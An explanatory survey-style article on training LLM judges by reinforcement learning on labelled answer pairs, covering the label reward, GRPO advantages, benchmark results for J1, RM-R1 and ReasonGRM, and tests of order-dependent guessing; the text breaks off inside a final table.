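# Training reasoning judges by reinforcement learning on labelled pairs of answers

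## How a judge is trained on pairs with a known better answer

A reasoning judge is a language model that reads a question and two candidate answers, writes an assessment of them, and then names the better one. Papers also call it a generative reward model or an LLM-as-a-judge. Developers use these judges to evaluate models in place of slow and costly human raters. They also use them to train models. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose main training reward came from a judge that compared the model's answers with fixed reference answers.

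Since the spring of 2025, several research groups have trained judges by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The training data are pairs of answers, labelled to show which is better. The score depends mainly, often entirely, on whether the judge picked the better answer. It does not depend on the content of the judge's written assessment, or rationale.

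### One pair through one training step

*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a school maths question that asks for the height of a rectangular prism with a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base area of 16 square decimetres. One answer writes down the formula (volume equals base area times height), solves 96 = 16 × h and gets 6. The other divides 96 by 16 and gets 5. The dataset records that the first answer is better, and this record is the label.

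Each training example has a question and two answers, marked A and B, one of which is known to be correct. The judge receives the question and answers in a prompt with instructions. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instructs the judge to set out its criteria, compare the answers in detail and, where helpful, write a reference answer. The judge puts this reasoning between one pair of tags and its verdict, A or B, between another. Much of the prompt's wording predates reinforcement learning for judges. Its warnings against favouring an answer for its position, its length or the name of the assistant also appear in the prompt of MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces the MT-Bench prompt. MT-Bench also allowed a third verdict, which J1's main prompt drops.

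The judge then responds to this prompt several times, and its outputs differ because the software picks each word with some randomness. Whitehouse and colleagues draw 5 outputs per prompt. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *J4R*, draw 16 for each of the two orders of the answers, or 32 per pair. Suppose the judge produces 8 outputs. In one, it might redo the division, get 6 and choose A. In another, it might praise A for stating its formula and choose A without checking the arithmetic. In a third, it might choose B for its brevity.

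A short program extracts the verdict from each output and compares it with the label, but no person or program checks the rationale. A match earns 1 and a mismatch earns 0. The training algorithm uses these eight scores to update the model's weights, making the outputs that earned 1 more likely and the outputs that earned 0 less likely. Then it moves on to the next pair.

### Scalar reward models and the label reward

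The older tool for the same job is the scalar reward model. It takes a question $q$ and a single answer $a$ and returns one number $r(q,a)$, with no explanation. To compare two answers, as *JudgeBench* (2024) describes, one scores each separately and prefers the higher score. Developers usually build such a model by attaching a small output layer to a language model and fitting it to labelled pairs under the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference of scores into a probability. If $a^+$ is the better answer and $a^-$ the worse,

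$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,a^+) - r(q,a^-)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(q,a^+) - r(q,a^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In an illustration by Ye and colleagues the correct prism solution scores 5 and the wrong one 1. The difference of 4 gives a probability of about 0.98 and a loss of about 0.02. Equal scores would give 0.5 and 0.69.

Ye and colleagues object that a scalar model gives a human checker only a number, with no reasoning to inspect. They also object that the model tends to absorb whatever regularities the dataset contains, so if most of the preferred answers are long, it is likely to favour long answers. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third limitation, which is that a scalar model returns the same number every time, so running it repeatedly adds no information. A judge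 that writes can produce many different assessments, whose verdicts can then be combined by vote.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, give the reasoning judge and its reward in a compact form. The judge $\pi_\theta$, a language model with weights $\theta$, receives a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_a$ and $y_b$, and samples a rationale $c$ followed by a verdict $\hat{l}$:

$$(c, \hat{l}) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_a, y_b), \qquad R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

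where $l$ is the label. This $R$ is the label reward. The rationale $c$ does not appear in it. It can affect the reward only through the verdict that follows it, and whether it really does so is an empirical matter.

### Why a choice between two answers counts as verifiable

Reinforcement learning for language models had its clearest successes on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the result, such as a sum with a known total or code with a test suite. Xu and colleagues describe evaluation as a natural fit too, because the judge's output ends in one of a small set of outcomes. No rule can compute which of two poems is better, but if B is labelled as better, a program can compare that label with the judge's choice in one line of code.

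Whitehouse and colleagues built their training set on this observation. Of its 22,000 pairs, 5,000 come from competition mathematics and 17,000 from WildChat, a collection of ordinary requests to chatbots. For the WildChat pairs, they produced the worse answer by having a model respond to a distorted version of the request. Both kinds of pair go through the same training with the same reward.

Here, "verifiable" means that the judge's choice can be checked exactly against the label, so how well the reward reflects quality depends on the label. In the prism example, the label follows from arithmetic, and a reward of 1 means that the judge picked the true answer. For two poems, the label records somebody's preference or how somebody made the pair, and a reward of 1 means that the judge predicted that record.

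### Group relative policy optimization

Most of these judges learn through group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. A raw reward of 1 is hard to interpret by itself, since it might reflect a good output or an easy question. The method that GRPO simplifies, proximal policy optimization, handles this with a second network, usually about as large as the model in training, that predicts how much reward to expect. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and measures each reward against the group:

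$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The result $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of output $i$. Its sign determines whether the update makes that output more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly.

Take the prism pair with 8 outputs, 6 of them with the correct verdict. The mean reward is 0.75. The six correct outputs lie 0.25 above it and the two wrong ones 0.75 below, which gives a variance of (6 × 0.0625 + 2 × 0.5625) / 8 = 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct output therefore has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by $G$, the form that *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) writes out. Dividing by $G-1$ gives +0.54 and −1.62.)

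When rewards are either 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on $q$, the share of correct verdicts in the group. A correct verdict gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$.

| Correct verdicts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct output | Advantage of each wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
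| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Verdicts with the rarer outcome always get advantages of larger magnitude. When all eight verdicts agree, right or wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the label reward provides no training signal for that pair. The formula then divides zero by zero, which *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids by adding a small constant to the denominator. The scale of the reward makes no difference. Liu and colleagues use +1 for a correct result and −1 for an incorrect one, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives exactly the advantages in the table.

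The update itself works token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token $t$ of output $i$, GRPO computes the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ between the token's probability under the current weights and its probability under the weights that produced the sample. It then maximizes

$$\operatorname{mean}_{i}\ \operatorname{mean}_{t}\ \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big) \;-\; \beta D,$$

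where $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two models' output probabilities differ. The averages run over the tokens of each output and then over the outputs of the group. The clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once the ratio has left a narrow band around 1. The last term penalizes drift away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Its weight varies a good deal in practice. Whitehouse and colleagues set it to 0.01 for their smaller judge and to zero for the larger, while Liu and colleagues raised it to keep outputs in the right format and to avoid severe biases.

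The advantage in this formula has an index $i$ but no index $t$, so every token of an output receives the same advantage, as *DeepSeekMath* specifies and *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) points out for binary rewards. In the prism group, the rationale that redid the division and the one that only praised the formula both end in A, so every token of both gets +0.58. A rationale that correctly works out the height as 6 but then mistakenly names B gets −1.73 on every token, including the correct arithmetic. The rationales in J1 settle at around 500 tokens for most versions of the pairwise judge, so checking a single letter sets the direction of the update for several hundred unchecked tokens.

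The effects of training add up over many pairs. If checking the arithmetic leads to correct verdicts more often than admiring the layout does, checking will receive more positive advantages in the long run. The method relies on this statistical link between good reasons and correct verdicts. If a surface cue predicts the label just as well, the advantages don't favour the better reason.

### Measuring a judge

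The simplest measure is label accuracy, the share of pairs on which the verdict matches the label. It doesn't show whether a judge changes its choice when the two answers trade places, as many judges are known to do. Researchers therefore often run each pair twice, once in each order, and compute two more numbers. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer both times. Consistent accuracy is the share on which it picks the correct answer both times. For the prism pair to count towards consistent accuracy, the judge must name A when the correct solution comes first and B when it comes second.

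The measures can differ widely for the same judge. A judge that always says A has a label accuracy of 50% over the two orders, but its consistency and consistent accuracy are both zero. A judge that guesses at random also has a label accuracy of 50%, with a consistency of 50% and a consistent accuracy of 25%. Whitehouse and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model not specially trained as a judge, on pairs with objectively correct answers. It scored 54.7% in one order and 54.1% in the other, but it judged only 30.2% of the pairs correctly in both orders, and its verdict changed with the order on 44.1%.

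Four public benchmarks supply most of the test pairs:

- RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.
- RM-Bench, with about 4,000 samples, tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content and resists differences in style.
- JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, each of which sets a correct against an incorrect answer from the same strong model.
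- PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 10,200 pairs with human preferences from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena and 12,700 pairs from tests with checkable answers.

Scores on these benchmarks are not all measured the same way. Whitehouse and colleagues report label accuracy, with the answers in a single random order, for RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE, and consistent accuracy for JudgeBench. Xu and colleagues use consistent accuracy for PPE too, so their PPE figures differ from those in the original scheme. A score of 45% is below chance for label accuracy but well above chance for consistent accuracy.

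### From prompted judges to reinforcement learning

The first judges of this kind were general models given a prompt, such as the one for MT-Bench, with no special training. By 2023 some groups were training models to judge, commonly by having them imitate judgments written by a stronger model. In 2024, work on generative verifiers recast scoring as next-token prediction, so that a language model could score answers without an added output layer. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) compared a judge that names the better answer immediately with one that reasons first. It trained the second on the model's own rationales, keeping only those that had led to a correct verdict.

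The preprint *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) introduced Con-J, a judge that Ye and colleagues trained in a related way. For each labelled pair, they sampled eight judgments from the model and sorted them by whether the verdict matched the label. Sometimes all eight verdicts were the same, which left nothing to contrast, so they also prompted the model with a hint that one or the other answer was better and collected a judgment for each side. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the correct judgments more likely relative to the incorrect ones. They found that training the model only to imitate correct judgments was not enough, and suggested that it may learn the phrasing those judgments share without learning when each one applies. For example, "answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is correct for some pairs, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped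 is correct for others. They also had people and models grade the rationales, and reported that preference training made the rationales more accurate. Because the judgments had been selected only by their verdicts, this is early evidence that training on verdicts can improve the reasoning behind them.

Whitehouse and colleagues describe two further predecessors. Self-Taught Evaluators (2024) fine-tuned a judge on its own rationales, keeping only those that passed a filter. EvalPlanner (January 2025) had the judge write an evaluation plan and then follow it, and trained it with two rounds of DPO. All of these methods used the label to sort the model's own judgments, but they collected the judgments in batches and trained on the stored results. Under GRPO, the judge writes new rationales throughout training and is rewarded for what the current model produces.

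The change of method followed DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released openly in January 2025. In *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) treat it as a milestone because it matched OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and showed that reinforcement learning alone could produce behaviours such as revisiting earlier steps, without human-written reasoning to copy. This suggested that rewarding a judge for its final verdict might produce similar reasoning, as rewarding the final answer had in mathematics.

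The first attempts appeared within about three months. In April 2025 Liu and colleagues presented DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own evaluation principles, critiques each answer against them and scores it from 1 to 10. They first fine-tuned the model briefly on filtered examples. At this stage, when they put the correct choice into the prompt as a hint, the model sometimes cut its critique short, especially on reasoning tasks, because it could reach the verdict without assessing the answers. They took this as an argument for reinforcement learning, in which the model has to find the verdict without help.

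Chen and colleagues published JudgeLRM the same spring and claimed to be first to train small judges by reinforcement learning. Their reward has more parts than the label reward. The judge scores both answers from 1 to 10, gaining 2 points if the order of its scores matches the recorded order and losing 1.5 if it does not. It also earns smaller bonuses for scores close to the recorded ones, a wide enough margin between the two scores, and correct formatting. None of these terms depends on the rationale's content. J1 and *RM-R1* (2025) followed in May. *RM-R1* trained its judges on synthesized reasoning examples before reinforcement learning on preference data.

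### Two open questions

Guessing rarely earns a reward on a maths problem with a numerical answer, because there are too many possible numbers, but a random choice between A and B matches the label half the time. The label reward treats a lucky verdict the same as a reasoned one and reinforces whatever text came before it. A high training score therefore doesn't establish whether the judge's rationale is a real assessment that leads to the verdict, or how much the reward encourages guessing.

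## The view that a correct label is enough supervision

Most of the groups that train reasoning judges think a correct label is nearly all the supervision a judge needs. Nobody has to define a good assessment or pay experts to grade rationales. The judge tries many ways of assessing each pair and is rewarded for those that end in the right verdict, and habits that work on one pair tend to work on the next. Whitehouse and colleagues, whose J1 is the fullest statement of this view, say that their method directly optimizes the quality of the judge's thoughts. Strictly, it optimizes verdicts, and the claim is that a judge reaches better verdicts through better thoughts.

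An appendix to *RM-R1* gives a reason to expect this of reinforcement learning in particular. Suppose a judge can follow a sound cue, such as whether the arithmetic is right, or a surface cue, such as length. Call $D$ the cases where the two cues disagree. Training by imitation normally uses only examples that passed some quality filter, an event $H$. If disagreements are more common among the examples that failed the filter, then

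$$P(D \mid H) < P(D),$$

because $P(D)$ is a weighted average of the rates among the passes and the failures. For example, if half of the examples pass, and the cues disagree in 5% of the passes and 25% of the failures, the overall rate is 15%. A model that imitates the passes meets a disagreement a third as often as it will in use, so it has little chance to learn that the surface cue is unreliable. Reinforcement learning also trains on the judge's failures, where the disagreements are.

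The argument assumes that a judge loses reward by following the surface cue, but the same work contains a counterexample. Much of its data came from Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a public collection of labelled pairs. In roughly 30% of that collection, the worse answers consistently contained a stray formatting marker that the better answers lacked. A judge that looked only for the marker would have earned full reward on those pairs. The developers noticed these pairs and removed them.

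### J1's pairs and output formats

No human had to rank the answers in J1's 22,000 training pairs. For WildChat requests, the worse answer is a response to a distorted version of the request. For competition problems, it is a model's attempt that did not reach the known correct result.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained judges with four output formats. In the first, the judge writes a rationale and then a verdict. In the second, it writes a rationale and a score for each answer, and earns the reward if the better answer has the higher score. In the third, it writes scores and a verdict, but only the verdict counts toward the reward. At 8 billion parameters, judges trained with these three formats have almost the same label accuracy (59.2%, 59.7% and 59.3%) on PPE Correctness, the set of PPE pairs with checkable answers.

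The fourth format, a pointwise judge, is the most interesting for the argument about labels. It scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10. During training, the judge scores the two answers in each pair separately and gets a reward of 1 if the answer labelled better has the higher score. The labels don't include target scores, so the judge has to develop its own scale from thousands of comparisons.

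The scale is usable. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this format ranked 42.9% of the PPE Correctness pairs correctly and gave both answers the same score on 25.1%. After training, it ranked 53.8% correctly and tied on 9.4%. A pointwise judge sees one answer at a time, so it can't favour whichever comes first. The fair comparison is therefore with the consistent accuracy of the ordinary pairwise J1 of the same size, which was 39.1%. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a single model, built on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, on pairwise and pointwise tasks together. Its label accuracy on PPE Correctness was 76.8%, compared with 74.6% for the purely pairwise version.

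### The same data under two training methods

The best-controlled evidence in J1 is its comparison with EvalPlanner, the earlier judge trained through two rounds of direct preference optimization. Both used the same synthetic pairs and Llama base models. The figures below are percentages, showing consistent accuracy for FollowBenchEval and JudgeBench and label accuracy for the other three benchmarks. FollowBenchEval is a set of 205 pairs that test whether an answer obeys several constraints at once.

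| Model | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained as a judge | 54.7 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 | 30.2 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 52.8 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| J1 8B | 59.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, untrained as a judge | 65.7 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 70.2 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 65.4 |
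| J1 70B | 72.9 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 |

J1's lead over EvalPlanner is large at 8B. EvalPlanner's training left the model slightly worse than its base on PPE Correctness, while J1's added 4.5 points. At 70B the lead shrinks to 2.7 points on PPE Correctness and disappears on RewardBench. PPE Correctness has 12,700 pairs, so the standard error of a score is about 0.4 points and a lead of 2.7 is unlikely to be luck. JudgeBench has 350 pairs and a standard error of about 2.6 points, so J1's lead of 3.4 at 70B could easily be noise.

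J1 and EvalPlanner differ in more than their training algorithm, but the other differences explain little of the gain. When Whitehouse and colleagues gave J1 a plan-first prompt like EvalPlanner's, its 8B version still scored 58.9% on PPE Correctness. J1 also trains on both orders of each pair to make its verdicts less dependent on order, but with one random order per pair it still scored 58.3%. Most of the 8B gain therefore seems to come from rewarding the judge on outputs it generates during training.

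This comparison is good evidence for reinforcement learning over the older method, but weaker evidence that labels are enough, because EvalPlanner also learned from labels. Neither judge had any supervision on its reasons, so we can't tell from the comparison what such supervision would have added.

### What the trained judges write

Whitehouse and colleagues also report that, in its rationales, J1 sets out criteria suited to the question, writes its own reference answer, compares both candidates with it, and sometimes rechecks and corrects its initial judgment. The pointwise judge describes what an ideal answer would contain and how the candidate falls short. Whitehouse and colleagues take these behaviours as signs that the judge has learned systematic evaluation strategies.

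J1's judge writes criteria and a reference answer because its prompt asks for them. The prompt doesn't ask it to recheck its first assessment, so rechecking is better evidence of something learned in training. But all of these behaviours are observed only in the judge's text. A rationale can contain the words "let me check again" even when the verdict would have been the same without the check, and a reader can't tell this from the rationale.

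### Whether a judge needs good examples first

J1 applies reinforcement learning directly to a general model. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise trains its judges to reason without any written reasoning as training data. These judges can also use more computation at inference on queries where the right reward is not obvious.

*RM-R1* disagrees and calls reinforcement learning alone insufficient. Its judge first learns to imitate about 8,700 worked judgments from stronger models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, about a quarter of which reached the wrong verdict. OpenAI's o3 was given each of those drafts with the correct answer and wrote a new justification. The judge then trains by reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

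The judge follows a procedure called a chain of rubrics. It first classifies the request as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning task such as mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. For a chat task, it writes weighted criteria, justifies the weights, and compares the answers on each criterion.

The developers added these parts one at a time to Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

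| Training and prompt | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Untrained as a judge | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with a plain prompt | 89.5 |
| The same, with rubrics in the prompt | 90.1 |
| The same, with separate instructions for chat and reasoning | 90.8 |
| The same, after imitating worked judgments (the full RM-R1) | 91.4 |

The view that labels are enough fits these numbers better than it fits the developers' summary. Reinforcement learning with a plain prompt, rewarded for the verdict and for correct formatting, accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points. The worked judgments account for 0.6, about one standard error on a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs. They also raise accuracy on ordinary chat from 92.3% to 95.3% but lower it on reasoning from 96.3% to 95.2%.

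The developers have two other reasons for wanting the examples. Without them, training became unstable near the end, with a sharp drop in reward, and the judge's criteria could be shallow. In one case, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One answer lists eleven, including some that are not typical of the disease, and the other lists seven with explanations. A 14B judge trained without the examples chose relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity as its criteria, left out accuracy, and preferred the longer list. RM-R1 gave accuracy the highest weight, identified the doubtful symptoms and chose the other answer. This case shows that a judge can write a well-organized assessment that misses the main point, though not how often that happens.

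Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, tried to get the benefit of good examples without a stronger teacher. They began with QwQ-32B, an open model that already reasons at length, and trained it on verdicts alone, skipping any pair on which its sampled verdicts were all right or all wrong. The resulting judge then generated several rationales per pair. Among those with a correct verdict, Chen and colleagues kept the one with the highest value of

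$$R^* = \bar{p}(\text{rationale}) \times \bar{p}(\text{verdict}),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability the model gave to each token it wrote. The idea is that a rationale which the model wrote with confidence, and which made it confident of the right verdict, probably wandered less. They fine-tuned the original QwQ-32B on the selected rationales, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning on pairs that the model still sometimes got wrong.

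On RewardBench, the starting model scored 90.4%, the first round of label-only training raised this to 92.0%, and everything afterwards added 0.3 points. Among rationales with correct verdicts, further selection by $R^*$ also made little difference on this benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 71.3% before training, 81.9% after imitating randomly chosen rationales with correct verdicts, and 82.1% after imitating those selected by $R^*$. Selection added 0.8 points on each of two Qwen models.

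By 2026 it had become common to train judges with a short warm-up followed by reinforcement learning. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) start with a small set of curated judgments, then train the judge either on stored good and bad examples, built with help from a separate critic model, or on fresh outputs with a rule-based reward. They report that their judge surpasses both generative and classifier-based judges without additional human labels.

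### Gains from extra computation

A judge that writes 500 tokens before its verdict does far more computation than one that answers immediately. Perhaps training mostly teaches the judge to use that extra computation, and any model that reasoned at the same length would judge equally well.

Some results support this view. QwQ-32B scored 90.4% on RewardBench without being trained as a judge. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family, scored 89.5% after RM-R1's plain reinforcement learning. The prompts differed, so the gap means little, but general training in reasoning seems to have helped about as much as training on labelled pairs.

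RM-R1 also tests the effect of computation directly, by training versions of a 14B judge with limits between 512 and 8,192 tokens. All versions used the same data and settings, and each had the same limit in training and testing. Accuracy rose clearly with the limit. J1's pointwise judge gains from more computation without further training. Averaging 32 scores for each answer raised the 8B version from 53.8% to 60.7% on PPE Correctness and the 70B version from 65.0% to 74.8%. Part of the gain comes from breaking ties, because before averaging the 70B judge scored both answers equally on 13.7% of the pairs.

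Training on labels still helps in other comparisons that hold the amount of thinking closer to constant. J1 clearly beats EvalPlanner at 8B, although EvalPlanner also writes before it decides. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, averaged 54.7% over the five benchmarks in J1's evaluation, against 61.9% for J1 8B. Qwen3-32B may be the most useful case because Whitehouse and colleagues ran it in thinking mode both before and after training, so its improvement can't come from starting to reason. Ordinary pairwise training raised its label accuracy on PPE Correctness from 66.5% to 74.6%.

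The gain is smaller for the version trained on both pairwise and pointwise tasks. Its average over the five benchmarks rose from 77.3% to 80.8%, and its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 70.8% to 71.4%, or about two pairs out of 350. None of these comparisons holds the number of tokens equal for both judges, or gives the untrained judge extra votes until both use the same amount of computation. Extra computation therefore explains a good part of the improvement over ordinary chat models, but probably not all of it.

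### Scalar reward models with more data

A scalar reward model gives a score without writing a rationale, and it takes much less compute to run. If it judges as well as a reasoning judge after training on enough pairs, writing the rationale may be a waste of compute. *RM-R1* reports scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, as do Chen and colleagues for ReasonGRM. RMB covers 49 scenarios and tests whether answers are helpful and harmless.

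| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1, from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | reasoning | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1, from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | reasoning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
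| ReasonGRM, from QwQ-32B | reasoning | 92.3 | 86.3 | 71.3 | 83.3 |

INF-ORM, the best scalar model, scores highest on RewardBench but falls far behind on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better answer regardless of style. On the hardest of RM-Bench's three levels it scores 44.8%, below chance, so something about those pairs must bias it towards the worse answer. The stronger of the two 32B RM-R1 judges scores 76.7% on the same level. INF-ORM's failure looks like one that a rationale could prevent.

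The RM-R1 judge's advantage over INF-ORM is mostly in mathematics and code, where it leads by 26 and 17 points. It leads by 8 in chat and by less than 1 in safety. Its lead is largest on questions whose answer a judge can work out for itself. Solving a problem and comparing results is a good way to assess an answer, but success at this is little evidence of how well a judge weighs the merits of two essays.

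Among small models, scalar models often score higher than reasoning judges. The 8B Skywork model beats the 7B RM-R1 judge by 3.6 points on average. On PPE Correctness, ArmoRM, an 8B scalar model trained on a million pairs, scores 61.2%, compared with 59.2% for J1 8B. However, J1 used about 45 times fewer pairs than ArmoRM, which is a real argument in its favour.

In the comparison most closely matched for size and data, the scalar model beat the reasoning judge. DeepSeek trained both at 27B, each on 237,000 preference pairs. According to figures that Whitehouse and colleagues collected, the scalar model scored 66.7% on PPE Correctness and the judge, DeepSeek-GRM, scored 59.8%. Their own 32B judge, J1, scores much higher than either, but much of its lead over scalar models comes from the model it was built on, Qwen3-32B, which already scored 66.5% before being trained as a judge.

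The scalar models in these tables learned from at most a million pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2, the 2025 successor to the Skywork models, used tens of millions, but none of the three comparisons includes it. The comparisons show that good 32B reasoning judges outscore the earlier generation of scalar models, but not whether a scalar model trained on far more data would match them.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) compare reasoning judges with scalar reward models by the performance of the models trained with them. They train a judge with verifiable rewards, then use its comparisons to train a second model. They report better results than with scalar reward models, both on mathematics and physics and on instruction-following tasks with no checkable answer. The J1 team describe this as their follow-up work. Such results are stronger evidence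 than accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, since a reward model exists to train other models, although training also exposes weaknesses in a judge that a fixed set never would.

### What accuracy on labelled pairs can establish

J1 learned from two sources of synthetic pairs and improved on benchmarks with other questions and answers from many other models. Memorized labels can't explain that improvement, and neither can a shortcut that works only on the training data. A shortcut that works on both the training data and the benchmarks could still have helped.

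The scores also overstate the judges' ability, because a guess is right half the time. Suppose a judge can identify the better answer in a share $k$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Its label accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)/2$, which gives $k = 2a - 1$. Under this idealized assumption, J1 8B can identify the better answer in about 18% of the PPE Correctness pairs, EvalPlanner 8B in about 6%, and the best 32B version of J1 in about 54%. Real judges can also be partly sure of an answer, but the calculation shows how much guessing is compatible with J1 8B's accuracy of 59%. In the current abstract of J1, Whitehouse and colleagues claim that it beats o3 and DeepSeek-R1 only on some benchmarks, and o3, a model from early 2025, remains ahead on JudgeBench by 75.7% to 71.4%.

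The options in a question can also help a model find the answer. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions in mathematics and engineering. The accuracy of o3 fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and that of Qwen3-235B from 69.3% to 55.6%. In one example, the Qwen model had worked backwards from the options, and without them it made false assumptions and reached a wrong answer. Some of the drop is to be expected, since producing an answer is harder than choosing one. A judge comparing two answers gets similar help, because it can look for mistakes where they differ. It may pick the better answer of a pair but miss the same mistake in an answer it sees alone.

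Label accuracy, like the label reward, depends only on the verdict, not on the rationale. Replacing every rationale in a J1 evaluation with unrelated text would not change the score if the verdicts stayed the same.

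## The view that order-dependent verdicts reveal guessing

A judge that chose an answer for its quality should choose it again when the two answers swap places. Xu and colleagues, at Salesforce AI Research, found that many judges fail this test on hard reasoning questions. They compared eleven judges on JudgeBench and on three benchmarks without reasoning problems. The judges were far less consistent on JudgeBench, including those trained by reinforcement learning. They conclude that an inconsistent judge "is randomly guessing, rather than substantively assessing".

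In one of their pairs, the question is to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. Both answers derive the same formula, $b = 7(k-1)/(9-k)$, and try values of $k$ in turn. One stops at $k=7$, finds base 21 and gives 21 as the sum. The other also tries $k=8$, finds base 49 and correctly gives 70. The two answers are otherwise almost identical, so a judge that doesn't detect where each search stops may have little basis for the choice it has to make.

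### Coin tosses and position preferences

A judge that can't tell two answers apart might choose at random each time, or it might follow a habit, such as always choosing the first answer. A judge with that habit fails the swap test on every pair, even though its verdicts are biased rather than random.

Suppose that on a share $g$ of the pairs the judge ignores the content and names the first answer with probability $p$, independently in each run. On the other pairs it is consistent. It changes its choice whenever it names the same position twice, so the share of inconsistent pairs is

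$$I = g\,\big(p^2 + (1-p)^2\big).$$

CompassJudger-7B, the judge that Xu and colleagues trained further, was inconsistent on 31% of the JudgeBench pairs. If its guesses were fair coin tosses ($p = 0.5$), the bracket equals one half, and the judge must have guessed on 62% of the pairs. If it had a fixed preference ($p = 1$), the bracket equals 1, and position decided the verdict on only 31%. For a judge that leans towards the first answer 80% of the time ($p = 0.8$), the figure is 46%.

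The two explanations also give different estimates of how many pairs the judge got right by assessing the answers. It chose correctly in both orders on 49.1% of the pairs. If it guessed by fair coin toss, it would get a quarter of the guessed pairs right in both orders by luck. That accounts for about 16 percentage points and leaves 34% that it assessed correctly. If it instead chose a fixed position on the pairs it couldn't assess, it would never get those right in both orders, so the estimate would be the full 49%.

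Guessing by independent fair coin tosses can't make a judge inconsistent on more than 50% of pairs, apart from sampling error. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, from a sample of 1,120 pairs. A judge that could declare a tie, and chose without regard to position, would reach at most two thirds, so this model must have favoured a position. The rates for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (25.3%) and a 4B Qwen model (44.4%) could come from either guessing or favouring a position.

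### Accuracy in each order

A better test compares the judge's accuracy in the two orders. If the better answers come mostly first in one run and mostly second in the other, a position preference raises accuracy in one run and lowers it in the other, while unbiased guessing leaves the two about equal.

Whitehouse and colleagues report both accuracies on JudgeBench for several judges built on Llama models:

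| Judge | Accuracy in one order | Accuracy in the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
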